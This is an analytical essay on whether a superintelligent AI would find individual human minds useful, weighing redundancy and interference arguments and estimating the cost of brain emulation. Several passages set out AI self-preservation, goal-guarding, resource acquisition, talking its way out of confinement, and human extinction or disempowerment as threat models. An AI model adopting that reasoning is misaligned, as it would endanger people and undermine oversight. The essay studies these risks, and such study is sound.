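# Would a superintelligent AI have any use for individual human minds?

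## The question, its terms and the argument in premises

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, and people who expect one have long disagreed about what it would do with humanity. Some predict that it might copy human minds into software, absorb them into itself or put them to work. Some people hope for this, as a way to outlive the body or to join something greater than themselves, and others dread it. Both groups assume that the system would want the minds, but it could have no use for individual human minds, and those running inside it might only get in its way.

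That sceptical claim contains two arguments. According to the redundancy argument, a superintelligence can get whatever human minds could do for it in another way, with fewer resources. According to the interference argument, human minds running as software inside a superintelligence would make it work worse. Either argument could hold without the other, because redundant minds might do no harm and disruptive ones might be impossible to replace.

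### The terms

Writers define superintelligence differently. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts use the term for a system that surpasses the brightest human minds across all domains, and others for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A system that outthinks each single person might still learn something by polling a million of them, but one that outthinks all of them together has much less to gain, which strengthens the case that it would have no use for individual human minds.

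An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a running software emulation of one particular person's brain. Nobody has made one of a human being. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the procedure that many expect to come first. Technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. This destroys the original brain. He also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices learn to imitate single neurons and then replace them, and a nondestructive method, which would need far finer brain imaging than he expected to be available soon. If the program is started some time after the scan, Chalmers calls it delayed uploading. Until then, the data is a stored scan, which does not think or pursue goals.

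Chalmers thinks an upload would be conscious if the emulation were good enough, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original. The two arguments mostly don't depend on these questions, because they concern what an upload does and the resources it needs. The questions do matter if the AI cares about conscious life.

The claim concerns individual minds, meaning one person's memories, character and goals working together as a unit. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy is separate from the surgeon's mind in this sense, and a superintelligence could copy that knowledge without taking any interest in the surgeon. Software may not naturally divide into such units. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own personalities, so that a population of them would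 resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of lasting persons.

"Use" also needs defining. The blog commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from merely instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve its final ones. Bostrom illustrates this with survival. Most people value survival for its own sake, but a machine that didn't could still protect itself, because it can do more for its goal if it still exists next year. Likewise, a human mind has instrumental use to an AI if running or reading it helps with some other goal, and final value if the AI wants it for its own sake. Saying that a mind is "of no use" denies only its instrumental value. An AI could still keep such a mind for its own sake, as an owner may keep a retired racehorse in comfort.

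### Why an AI's goals need not include people

Bostrom argues that we cannot count on a mind much wiser than ours to take an interest in us. His reason is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very stupid system cannot hold very complicated goals, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay clever for long. But a superintelligence could still want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

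The main philosophical objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. Chalmers observes that if intelligence brings rationality with it, an explosion of intelligence might also bring an explosion of morality. He leans towards David Hume's view that reason does not determine one's values, but does not claim to be certain. Bostrom replies by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will occur on a future Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty reveals moral truth and still be extremely powerful.

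The reply seems good, but Bostrom acknowledges that the thesis is only about what is possible, not which goals builders will give a machine or how hard it would be to give it kind ones. He also makes an exception for uploads. A superintelligence that began as an enhanced emulation of a human brain might inherit human motives, unless the uploading or the later enhancement corrupted them. The sceptical arguments therefore concern what Chalmers calls non-human-based AI, which engineers design or train without copying a brain.

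Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, allows some predictions about what such a system would do, even if its goals can be almost anything. Some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Resources matter most to the present question. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to want more than the hardware needed to run its own mind. More computing power would let it run faster and longer, and more matter would let it build backups and defences. Expansion would use few of its resources, because a single self-reproducing probe could start the settlement of a large part of the reachable universe. Even a system that cared about nothing beyond its home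 planet could devote the extra resources to planning how best to use that planet and to guarding it. Bostrom admits that the reasoning is less secure for agents with poor technology or with competitors of similar strength.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described the consequence for people in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined an AI able to rearrange matter at will. It would neither hate nor love you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People are useful to this AI as matter, regardless of who they are or what they know, and any other matter of the same composition would do equally well.

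J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to question the convergence thesis. In his models, if an AI's desires are picked at random, we should not think it more likely than not that its choices will promote its survival, its own improvement, new technology or the gathering of resources. A critic replied that the models leave out the relevant actions, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. The criticism seems fair to the extent that the thesis is about long plans rather than single choices. In any case, a sceptic about the usefulness of human minds need not assume that every AI would seek resources, only that the system has another use for the computing power an upload would occupy.

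Chalmers warns that if an AI values scientific progress but is neutral on human existence, we have no reason to expect humans to survive in the long run. He adds that our chances are still unclear if the AI values human existence only because it values all conscious or intelligent life.

### Four outcomes for humanity

Chalmers sorts the possible futures of people in a world with such systems into four.

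- **Extinction.** There are no people left.
- **Isolation.** People go on existing with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side or the other lives in a virtual world of its own.
- **Inferiority.** People and AI systems share a world and deal with one another, and people are the lesser party.
- **Integration.** People become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload.

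Chalmers ranks these outcomes by human self-interest and prefers integration. He suspects that inferiority may prove unworkable because the artificial systems would run so much faster than we do. The redundancy argument concerns why a superintelligence would permit any outcome other than extinction. If the argument is sound, human usefulness cannot be the reason. People would survive only because of the superintelligence's final values, some outside constraint, or its having no reason to bother with them. Chalmers mentions one such route to integration, AI systems designed to value our enhancement.

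Chalmers's categories don't cover every case, though. If humanity existed only as stored scans, it would not be living in isolation, but it would not quite be extinct either, since somebody could still run the scans. An upload used as a component of another system is also hard to place, because integration in Chalmers's sense makes the person a peer.

How much the AI's own attitude matters depends on who is in control. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first builders of superintelligence keep control of it and gain overwhelming power, so the fate of human minds would depend on what those builders want. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning civilisation, and people keep an economic role at least as owners and consumers. The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity loses control,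 and that extinction or permanent disempowerment probably follows. Whether the AI itself has any use for people matters in this case because humans no longer control it.

### The redundancy argument

Put in premises, the argument runs:

1. What is useful in a human mind is a function: some work that it does, or some information that it supplies.
2. A superintelligence can get that function in another way.
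3. The other way is cheaper, counting whatever else the same resources could have done.
4. Nothing else about the individual serves the superintelligence's goals.

Therefore a superintelligence has no use for individual human minds.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the nearest published version of this argument. It applies the argument to diversity of opinion, which people often name as the thing humans could still contribute. Even if a superintelligence would benefit from varied advice, it could design AI minds that are more varied than humans and use less energy. The supplement argues that an AI would keep humans around for their usefulness only if they were the best means to something it wanted, and that for almost any goal some other means would be better.

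Claims that machines will need humans tend to be claims that machines will need certain jobs done. In the forum thread *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a writer set out to collect such claims and had trouble finding good ones. One came from Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Another came from an interview with the novelist Vernor Vinge, who suggested that humanity is a kind of backup system, because if all the machines vanished, people would eventually build them again. A superintelligence with factories could reproduce without people, and one can at least imagine a sturdier backup than humanity.

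The thread also distinguishes two claims that a defender of human usefulness might make. The first is that the AI would lose something irreplaceable without humans, which contradicts the premise that it can get the function elsewhere. The second is that the AI would gain more by dealing with humans than by destroying them, even if it could replace them. This second claim is compatible with the possibility of a substitute and challenges only the premise about cost.

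For intellectual work, the premise that a substitute exists almost follows from the definition of superintelligence, because a system that outperforms people in virtually every domain does not need them for their performance. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* adds a second reason by describing biological minds as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds. It would be a coincidence if the best mind for a given job lay in that corner. The premise is weakest for a person's memories, because they are information rather than performance, and intelligence does not guarantee that a system can work out what happened in a particular kitchen in 1987.

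An upload could be possible and still be an inefficient use of resources. In the forum discussion *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?*, one commenter compares brains with flapping birds and conventional AI with jet engines, and asks how likely it is that evolution found the most efficient neural network possible. An upload also requires emulating most of the brain and a body. These are reasons for today's engineers to prefer conventional AI research, which is what the commenter was discussing. The comparison would be different for a mature superintelligence, which might already have the scan and would need resources to design a substitute. Still, Bostrom's point about technology favours the sceptic, since almost any agent has a reason to look for more efficient ways of turning what it has into what it wants.

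The last premise covers everything the others miss, and it is the only one that nobody can establish from general principles, because whether anything else about a person serves the AI's goals depends on what those goals are. Orthogonality doesn't settle the matter, since it allows equally for a superintelligence that treasures every human being and one that counts grains of sand.

### The interference argument

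This argument has no canonical published statement. The version below is a reconstruction from remarks that come close to it:

1. A running upload takes processing time, memory and energy from the system that hosts it.
2. An upload that takes part in the host's work slows or confuses that work.
3. An upload has goals of its own, and they differ from the host's.
4. The host cannot cheaply isolate uploads from the work that they would disturb.

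Therefore uploads running inside a superintelligence make it worse at achieving its goals.

One related argument is the remark in *If Anyone Builds It* that if you are building a power plant or designing an experiment, "humans will just slow you down". The supplement supports this with the examples of chess and medicine. A human working with a chess program beats a human playing alone but loses to the program playing alone, and doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. The supplement offers these examples as evidence that humans are unnecessary, but they also show that a weaker judge with a say in a decision can make a stronger judge's results worse. However, the examples involve living people outside the machine, and a system that is free to ignore bad advice need not suffer from it.

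The commenter who compared brains with birds makes a more closely related argument in *How much would it cost and how useful would an upload be?*. Somebody had apparently proposed building a superintelligence from the copied brains of highly intelligent dead people, with a committee of uploads and a series of error checks to stop any one of them from becoming a dictator. The commenter asks why anyone would start with humans if controlling them takes so much machinery. The commenter would rather have one simple network produce an answer and several others check it for hostile language or sabotaged code, with strict barriers to stop the first from colluding with its checkers. On this view, the brain is the wrong architecture for that because its connections are tangled and its signals indirect.

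This is the closest thing to a statement of the interference argument on a forum, but it differs from that argument in two ways. It is about human engineers choosing what to build, while the interference argument is about a superintelligence choosing what to run. It also describes the difficulty of isolating parts of a single mind from each other, which is probably much harder than isolating a whole upload from the rest of a computer.

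Chalmers argues that humans could not keep a superintelligence sealed in a virtual world, since it would understand human psychology well enough to talk its way out. That worry mostly disappears if the superintelligence is confining a human instead, but another part of his argument still applies. A perfectly sealed system is pointless to those outside, because it can be useful or interesting to them only by affecting them. An uploaded human mind could likewise help the superintelligence hosting it only through a channel through which it could also disturb its host.

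Rival goals matter because, as Bostrom argues, almost any agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals: a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. A host would therefore have to monitor any upload that could influence its decisions, which uses resources even if the upload never misbehaves.

### Four test cases

"Uploads running inside a superintelligence" covers very different arrangements, and the argument bites on them unequally. Four cases mark out the range.

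| Case | Is a mind running? | What can affect the host's other work |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scan | No | Only the storage that the data occupies |
| Isolated upload | Yes | Its demand for computing power |
| Consulted upload | On occasion | That demand, and its answers |
| Merged upload | Yes | Its thoughts and goals, as part of the host's own processing |

The argument barely applies to a stored scan of a person. The scan doesn't act on its goals or take part in any process, and a contributor to *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* thinks that keeping detailed scans of much of humanity would take few resources compared with those available in the Solar System.

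Only the complaint about resources applies to an isolated upload, and the host can adjust how much computing power the upload uses. Chalmers notes that the keepers of a simulated world could slow its clock, so a host could slow its uploads when it needed the hardware for something else. Using computing power hardly counts as interference, since every program does it, and the redundancy argument already includes it.

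Standard decision theory seems to support consulting an upload. Bostrom explains that in formal models information never has negative value, since an agent can always decide as it would have without it. He adds that the models leave out a good deal, including agents who can see into one another and the possibility that an agent cares about knowledge for its own sake. Consulting an upload also takes time, and an upload with an agenda might slant its answers. A host that understood the upload thoroughly could correct for the slant, but it might well be able to predict the answers too. The upload would then lose most of its usefulness, because information that will never change a decision is worth nothing.

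All four premises apply to the merged upload. Its slowness and mistakes enter the host's own thinking, its goals can influence the host's decisions, and isolating it would undo the merger. The host could make the upload fit by weakening its human habits and replacing its human aims. After enough editing, though, it is doubtful that an individual mind would remain to be judged useful or useless. Bostrom has doubted in later work that human-type minds would keep a niche in systems of specialised parts. A hive mind, in which many minds act as one agent, raises a similar doubt about the individual.

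The cases also show that something can be useless without being harmful. A stored scan that nobody will ever consult is useless, but all it does is take up space. Uselessness alone also doesn't lead to destruction. The AI needs a reason to destroy the scan, such as a better use for the atoms or the storage, and no stronger reason to hold back.

A superintelligent AI might need only a weak reason to preserve a human mind. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps acquiring resources to recount them, because each recount makes it slightly more certain and no other goal competes. Such an agent might erase the last scan of a human being to free a little storage. By the same reasoning, a faint preference for keeping people or a remote chance of needing the data could be enough to make it keep the scan.

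Being useful to an AI would not protect a person. An AI that wanted the contents of someone's brain might obtain them by destructive scanning, killing her for the information she held.

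## What a human mind costs to run, store or keep alive

The redundancy argument depends on the premise that human minds need more resources than whatever else could do their work. A superintelligence could keep a person as a running upload, a stored scan or a living body, and the resources needed differ enormously. The upload's requirements are the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how much of a brain a computer would have to imitate.

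### The price of detail

Later writers usually start from the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the inner workings that produce that behavior. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

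Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works, as long as they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Without that understanding, nobody would know which parts the computer could safely skip, so it would have to apply the rules to every part continually. This is largely why emulation would take so much computing power.

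The number of operations per second needed to emulate a brain is roughly the number of quantities to track, times the operations needed to update each one, times the number of updates per second. For an emulation that has to include the brain's metabolism, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the neurons into 10¹⁶ compartments and track 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. At 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, the total is 10²⁵ operations a second. Their other levels of detail range from ones that need much less computing power to ones that need an absurd amount.

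| What the computer tracks | Operations per second | Working memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Each neuron's firing and its connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| The electrical state of many compartments in each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolic chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| The whereabouts of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |
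| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

Sotala (2012) reports in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that Sandberg and Bostrom thought running a human mind would most likely take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second. He also reports their forecast that a million dollars would buy that much computing power sometime between 2019 and 2044. The early date was too optimistic, because supercomputers in the class of El Capitan, which performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, typically cost $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

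After seventeen more years of neuroscience, Zanichelli and colleagues still quote a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ and call the requirements "radically uncertain". An emulation might need to include the glial cells that surround neurons, or the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave, or neither. The team thinks the only way to find out is to build emulations of small animals and see which details matter.

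The novelist Charlie Stross wrote in *Uploads and betrayal* (1999) that the usual estimates might be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude if microtubules, which form part of a neuron's internal skeleton, did much of the brain's computing or held its long-term memories. He didn't claim that they do, only that nobody could rule it out until someone had worked out how the brain stores memories. The uncertainty matters more for uploads than for any other kind of software, because an upload that lost the person's memories would lose most of what made it that person.

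### What researchers can emulate so far

Researchers have come furthest with the fruit fly. In 2024 they completed a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian account of the work, a group at Berkeley turned the map into a model by adding a simple rule, under which each neuron accumulates current, fires at a threshold and then resets. The wiring and the number of synapses came from the map. A separate program predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because they couldn't measure these for each cell.

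When the group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does when a real fly finds something sweet. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

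In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body, which walks, grooms its head and feeds. The company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, which is an overstatement, at least in the sense of "upload" that matters here. As Троицкий вариант — Наука points out, the map doesn't record how strong the signal at each contact is or how the contact changes with learning, so it is doubtful that the model preserves anything this particular fly had learned. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which is the new part. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which seems very ambitious. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, holds shares in the company and is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors.

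A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, containing 166,700 neurons, came out in September 2026. It took ten years and 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two days after publication, a graduate student used the simulated neurons to steer a fly around the game Minecraft, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that other hobbyists soon had the model playing Doom and Super Mario 64. These demonstrations are weak evidence of how faithful the model is, but they show that a single graphics chip can run a nervous system of this size, so nearly all the expense is in making the map.

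For a mouse, with about 70 million neurons, both parts are harder. The largest fully imaged sample of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and people have finished checking only about 2 per cent of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified emulation of the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. One recent chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the emulation would have to run on several chips.

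Nobody has mapped a whole human brain at this resolution. The largest sample mapped is about a cubic millimetre, a little under a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Lu and colleagues nonetheless used more than 14,000 graphics chips to simulate a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu and colleagues derived the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, so the network had roughly the right layout but did not reproduce any person's actual wiring. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so simulating one day of experience would take between two and four months.

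The delay comes mostly from moving data. Since 2004, the processing power of leading supercomputers has grown about 42,000-fold, but their memory only about 540-fold. Chips therefore often sit idle until data arrives from elsewhere in the machine, which badly slows brain simulations because each neuron has so many connections. Software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though less in a densely connected network where many neurons fire at once.

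Zanichelli and colleagues think a moderately detailed emulation of a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI assembled from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even that emulation would leave out the long-term changes in synapses, so it could not form new memories. This might be acceptable to a host that only wanted to look up a person's past, but presumably not to a person hoping to live on inside a computer.

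Scanning a brain would cost more than running the resulting emulation for a while. With current methods, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Reconstruction costs roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, and at that price a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are harder to trace than a fish's, but the price is falling quickly as AI takes over the checking. One new system reportedly makes checking 84 times faster. The expense is a serious obstacle to uploading people soon, but it would be a much smaller one for a mature superintelligence, which would probably automate the rest of the work.

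### Matching a brain without copying it

A superintelligence that wants the work a brain does needn't reproduce the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computing needed. One was to count the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance, which gave plausible figures of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a second. Another was to take a part of the brain whose job computers already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain. He also estimated a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

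Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent. These figures are rough. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, he acknowledges that the experts who talked to him may have favoured low estimates, and he assumes that memory and communication don't slow the processor down.

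If a purpose-built mind as capable as a person needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the computing power for one upload simulated at the level of firing neurons could instead run 1,000 such minds. The computing power for an upload that also simulates metabolism could run ten billion, more than one for every person alive. Those minds are the upload's opportunity cost, the most valuable thing its host gives up by running it.

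The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Carlsmith's main method also models the brain, and his best guess for the model he considers most closely is also around 10¹⁵. If an upload required no more detail than that model, it would need about as much computing power as his purpose-built mind.

A better argument for purpose-built AI holds whatever the estimates are. An upload is only one of the programs that could do a given job as a human brain does it, so the cheapest program for that job can't cost more to run than the upload. It is likely to cost less because, as Sotala points out, evolution shaped the brain to suit biology rather than computers.

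Algorithms can also improve a great deal. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. An upload would benefit from faster chips and from more efficient code for simulating neurons. But the emulation also copies the person's methods of thinking, and if the host replaces enough of those, it no longer has the same mind.

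An upload also needs a virtual body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world would take several hundred trillion operations a second, and they report one calculation that puts a fully muscled virtual body at around a hundred trillion. They treat both as minor next to the computation needed to emulate the brain. Both are substantial, though, next to Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for matching a human at work, since the world alone would take perhaps a third to half of that. Uploads could share a world or accept a cruder one, but a program built to design turbines wouldn't need a virtual body or world at all.

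An uploaded human mind might still be useful for a job that no known program can do with less computation. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. For a rare task, running an upload from an existing scan might therefore take less computation than training a replacement, though a superintelligence could usually do the task itself.

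### Eight billion people

Suppose a superintelligence decided to run the minds of everyone alive. xAI's original Colossus could in theory perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, and each of its chips draws about 700 watts. The totals below scale this up to eight billion minds, ignoring cooling and the problems with memory.

| Operations per second for each mind | Clusters the size of Colossus | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
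|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 80,000 | 5.6 terawatts | One part in 70 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 80 million | 5,600 terawatts | One part in 70 billion |
| 10²² | 800 billion | 56 million terawatts | One part in 7 million |
| 10²⁵ | 800 trillion | 56 billion terawatts | One part in 7,000 |

Even the least demanding row requires more electricity than the world's power stations now supply. If all the world's AI data centres added up to a thousand clusters of this size, which is a generous assumption, they could run about one person in eighty at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 10¹⁸ they could run 100,000 people, and at 10²² they could run ten. At 10²⁵ they could run only one person, at a hundredth of real-time speed.

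Living brains use far less power than present hardware would need to run the same minds. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use 160 gigawatts, roughly a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The lowest figure in the table is 35 times higher, and the next is 35,000 times higher. Better chips could reverse the comparison.

A brain needs a body, and a whole adult uses around 100 watts. Growing food takes more energy than that, because crops capture only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them. The larger requirement is probably a habitable planet. People need farmland, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, so an AI that kept them alive could not cover the Earth in machinery or block out the Sun. Leaving the Earth all of its sunlight would take a little under one two-billionth of the Sun's output, which is tiny but about a million times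 more than all human brains consume.

Storing a brain scan takes almost no power but a great deal of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one brain, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. That is at least an eighth of the world's digital storage, which they put at about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression could shrink the scan to between one petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on how much detail it has to keep. Compressed scans of eight billion people would still need between 500 and 50 million times the world's storage, before any backups. Nobody yet knows what can safely be discarded, since that depends on which details an emulation needs.

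These numbers describe present storage technology, which is much bulkier than a brain. A human brain stores all its information in a little over a litre. If a superintelligence could store information as densely as neurons do, or could reliably preserve the tissue itself, an archive of all eight billion people would fit into a cube about 210 metres on each side.

### Bodies as batteries, brains as hardware

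Keeping people alive in pods to draw power from them, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*, would lose energy. A body can't give out more energy than it takes in as food, and most of what it gives out is low-temperature heat. A heat engine working between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C can turn at most about 5 per cent of that heat into useful work. A resting adult gives out about 100 watts, so the machines would get at most about 5 watts. An exercise bike would help, since muscles convert perhaps a quarter of their fuel into motion, but the machines would get more power by burning the food in a power station.

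People also have little value as raw material. Everyone alive together weighs around 400 million tonnes, less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. A system looking for carbon or iron would have far richer sources. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is better read as a warning that such a system would have no reason to spare people while it used up everything around them.

Brain tissue is more promising as hardware. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's figure, an H100 chip matches its speed but uses 35 times as much power. The brain also stores and processes information in the same place, which avoids much of the data movement that slows down large computers.

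Getting results out of a brain is much harder. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that surgeons using one of the best available probes can record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, while the patient's pulse and breathing move the brain against the probe. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and its users have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits a second. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record every neuron in a living human brain.

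Putting instructions into a brain is even harder. Biologists can use light to switch selected neurons on and off in genetically modified animals, but not in living people. The methods doctors use on people, such as magnetic stimulation through the skull, affect large groups of neurons at once. To reprogram a brain properly, an AI would have to alter its synapses. The brain does this itself by learning, which can take hours or years. Meanwhile the tissue would need oxygen, nutrients and protection from infection, and if any of these failed, the brain could not be restored from a backup as a program can.

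Much of this is a limitation of present instruments, and a superintelligence might build better ones. But if it did find neurons useful, it could grow them in a tank, arranged to suit the job. Such tissue would have no personal history or opinions. The AI could therefore use neurons because they are cheap and efficient without having any reason to want a particular person.

### Small costs

Stross did not expect superintelligences to compete with people for resources at first. He relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the computing power a human mind needs, which Sotala converts to about 10¹¹ operations a second. At that rate, eight clusters the size of Colossus could run the minds of everyone alive. Stross expected competition to begin perhaps many years later, once superintelligences had found uses for far more computing power than any human mind could need.

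By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a young superintelligence confined to data centres like today's would have to give up much of its own thinking to run even a modest number of uploads. Computing power would also be unusually valuable to it at that stage, because it could use that power to design better chips and find more energy.

A superintelligence that had a star's energy output could run all of humanity's minds at 10²⁵ operations a second each with less than a five-thousandth of its power. At 10¹⁸ operations a second each, the share would be far too small to affect almost any plan. Stross is right that it might find other uses for the energy, but running human minds would leave nearly all of it for them.

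Even a small use of resources is a reason not to run uploads if the AI gains nothing from them, just as Bostrom's paperclip-maker might erase a scan to free a little storage. Writers disagree about whether an AI would have any reason of its own to spend resources on people.

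## Whether uploaded minds would get in the way of a larger system

Uploads that needed almost no resources to run could still make a superintelligence work worse. They might take up hardware when other processes need it or keep much faster processes waiting. They might also think in a form that the rest of the system cannot use, need a lot of coordination, or have different goals from their host. Nobody can test this on uploads yet, but researchers have measured how people affect the AI systems they work with and how AI agents affect one another.

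### Competition for hardware

Processors running an upload cannot do other work at the same time, and a superintelligence would probably have other uses for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how automation is changing the company's research, contains a small example. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week it allotted 59 per cent fewer graphics chips to models of that class, but increased use by other models soon offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

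An upload would take up hardware that could do other work. The host system can plan for this, and the upload would disrupt it only by taking hardware that the host needs and had not planned to give up. Ordinary operating systems already guard against this by capping each program's share of the processor. An upload's needs would also be easy to predict, because an emulation that updates every part of the brain at every step needs about the same computing power whether the person is asleep or doing algebra. It might clog the connections between chips and memory, which brain simulations use heavily, but the host could give it its own chips.

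### Delay

A slow step can hold up a fast system far more than its size suggests. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the arithmetic. If a share *s* of a task must run at the old speed and the rest runs *k* times faster, then for the whole task

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and a machine can do 99 per cent of it a million times faster. The machine finishes its part in about nine seconds, but a mind working at human speed has to do the remaining 1 per cent, which takes a day. The whole project is therefore only about 100 times faster. If the machine could do the human part too, it would need less than a tenth of a second more.

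However fast the machine becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*, which is 100 here. Even if only a millionth of the project needed a human mind, about nine seconds out of the 100 days, the speed-up would fall by half, to 500,000.

These figures are for a person who thinks at human speed, but an upload could think faster. If it runs *m* times faster than a living brain, the first term in the formula shrinks from *s* to *s*/*m*. The table shows the same project with 1 per cent of the work going through an upload.

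| Speed of the upload | Time for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times slower than a living brain | 100 days | None |
| The same as a living brain | 1 day | About 100 |
| 1,000 times faster | 95 seconds | About 91,000 |
| A million times faster | 9 seconds | A million |

The first row is close to current technology, since the brain-sized network that Lu and colleagues simulated ran at about that speed. An upload that slow would cancel everything the host gained by being fast. On the hardware of a mature superintelligence, however, the delay could shrink to almost nothing. A faster upload needs more processors at once but for a shorter time, so an hour's worth of its thinking takes roughly the same total computation at any speed. The time signals take to travel between chips must limit an upload's speed at some point, and a purpose-built program could probably run faster still.

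Amdahl's law also describes only the time needed to finish one task. A host waiting for an upload's answer can work on something else. The wait is a serious problem only when the task is urgent or everything else depends on it.

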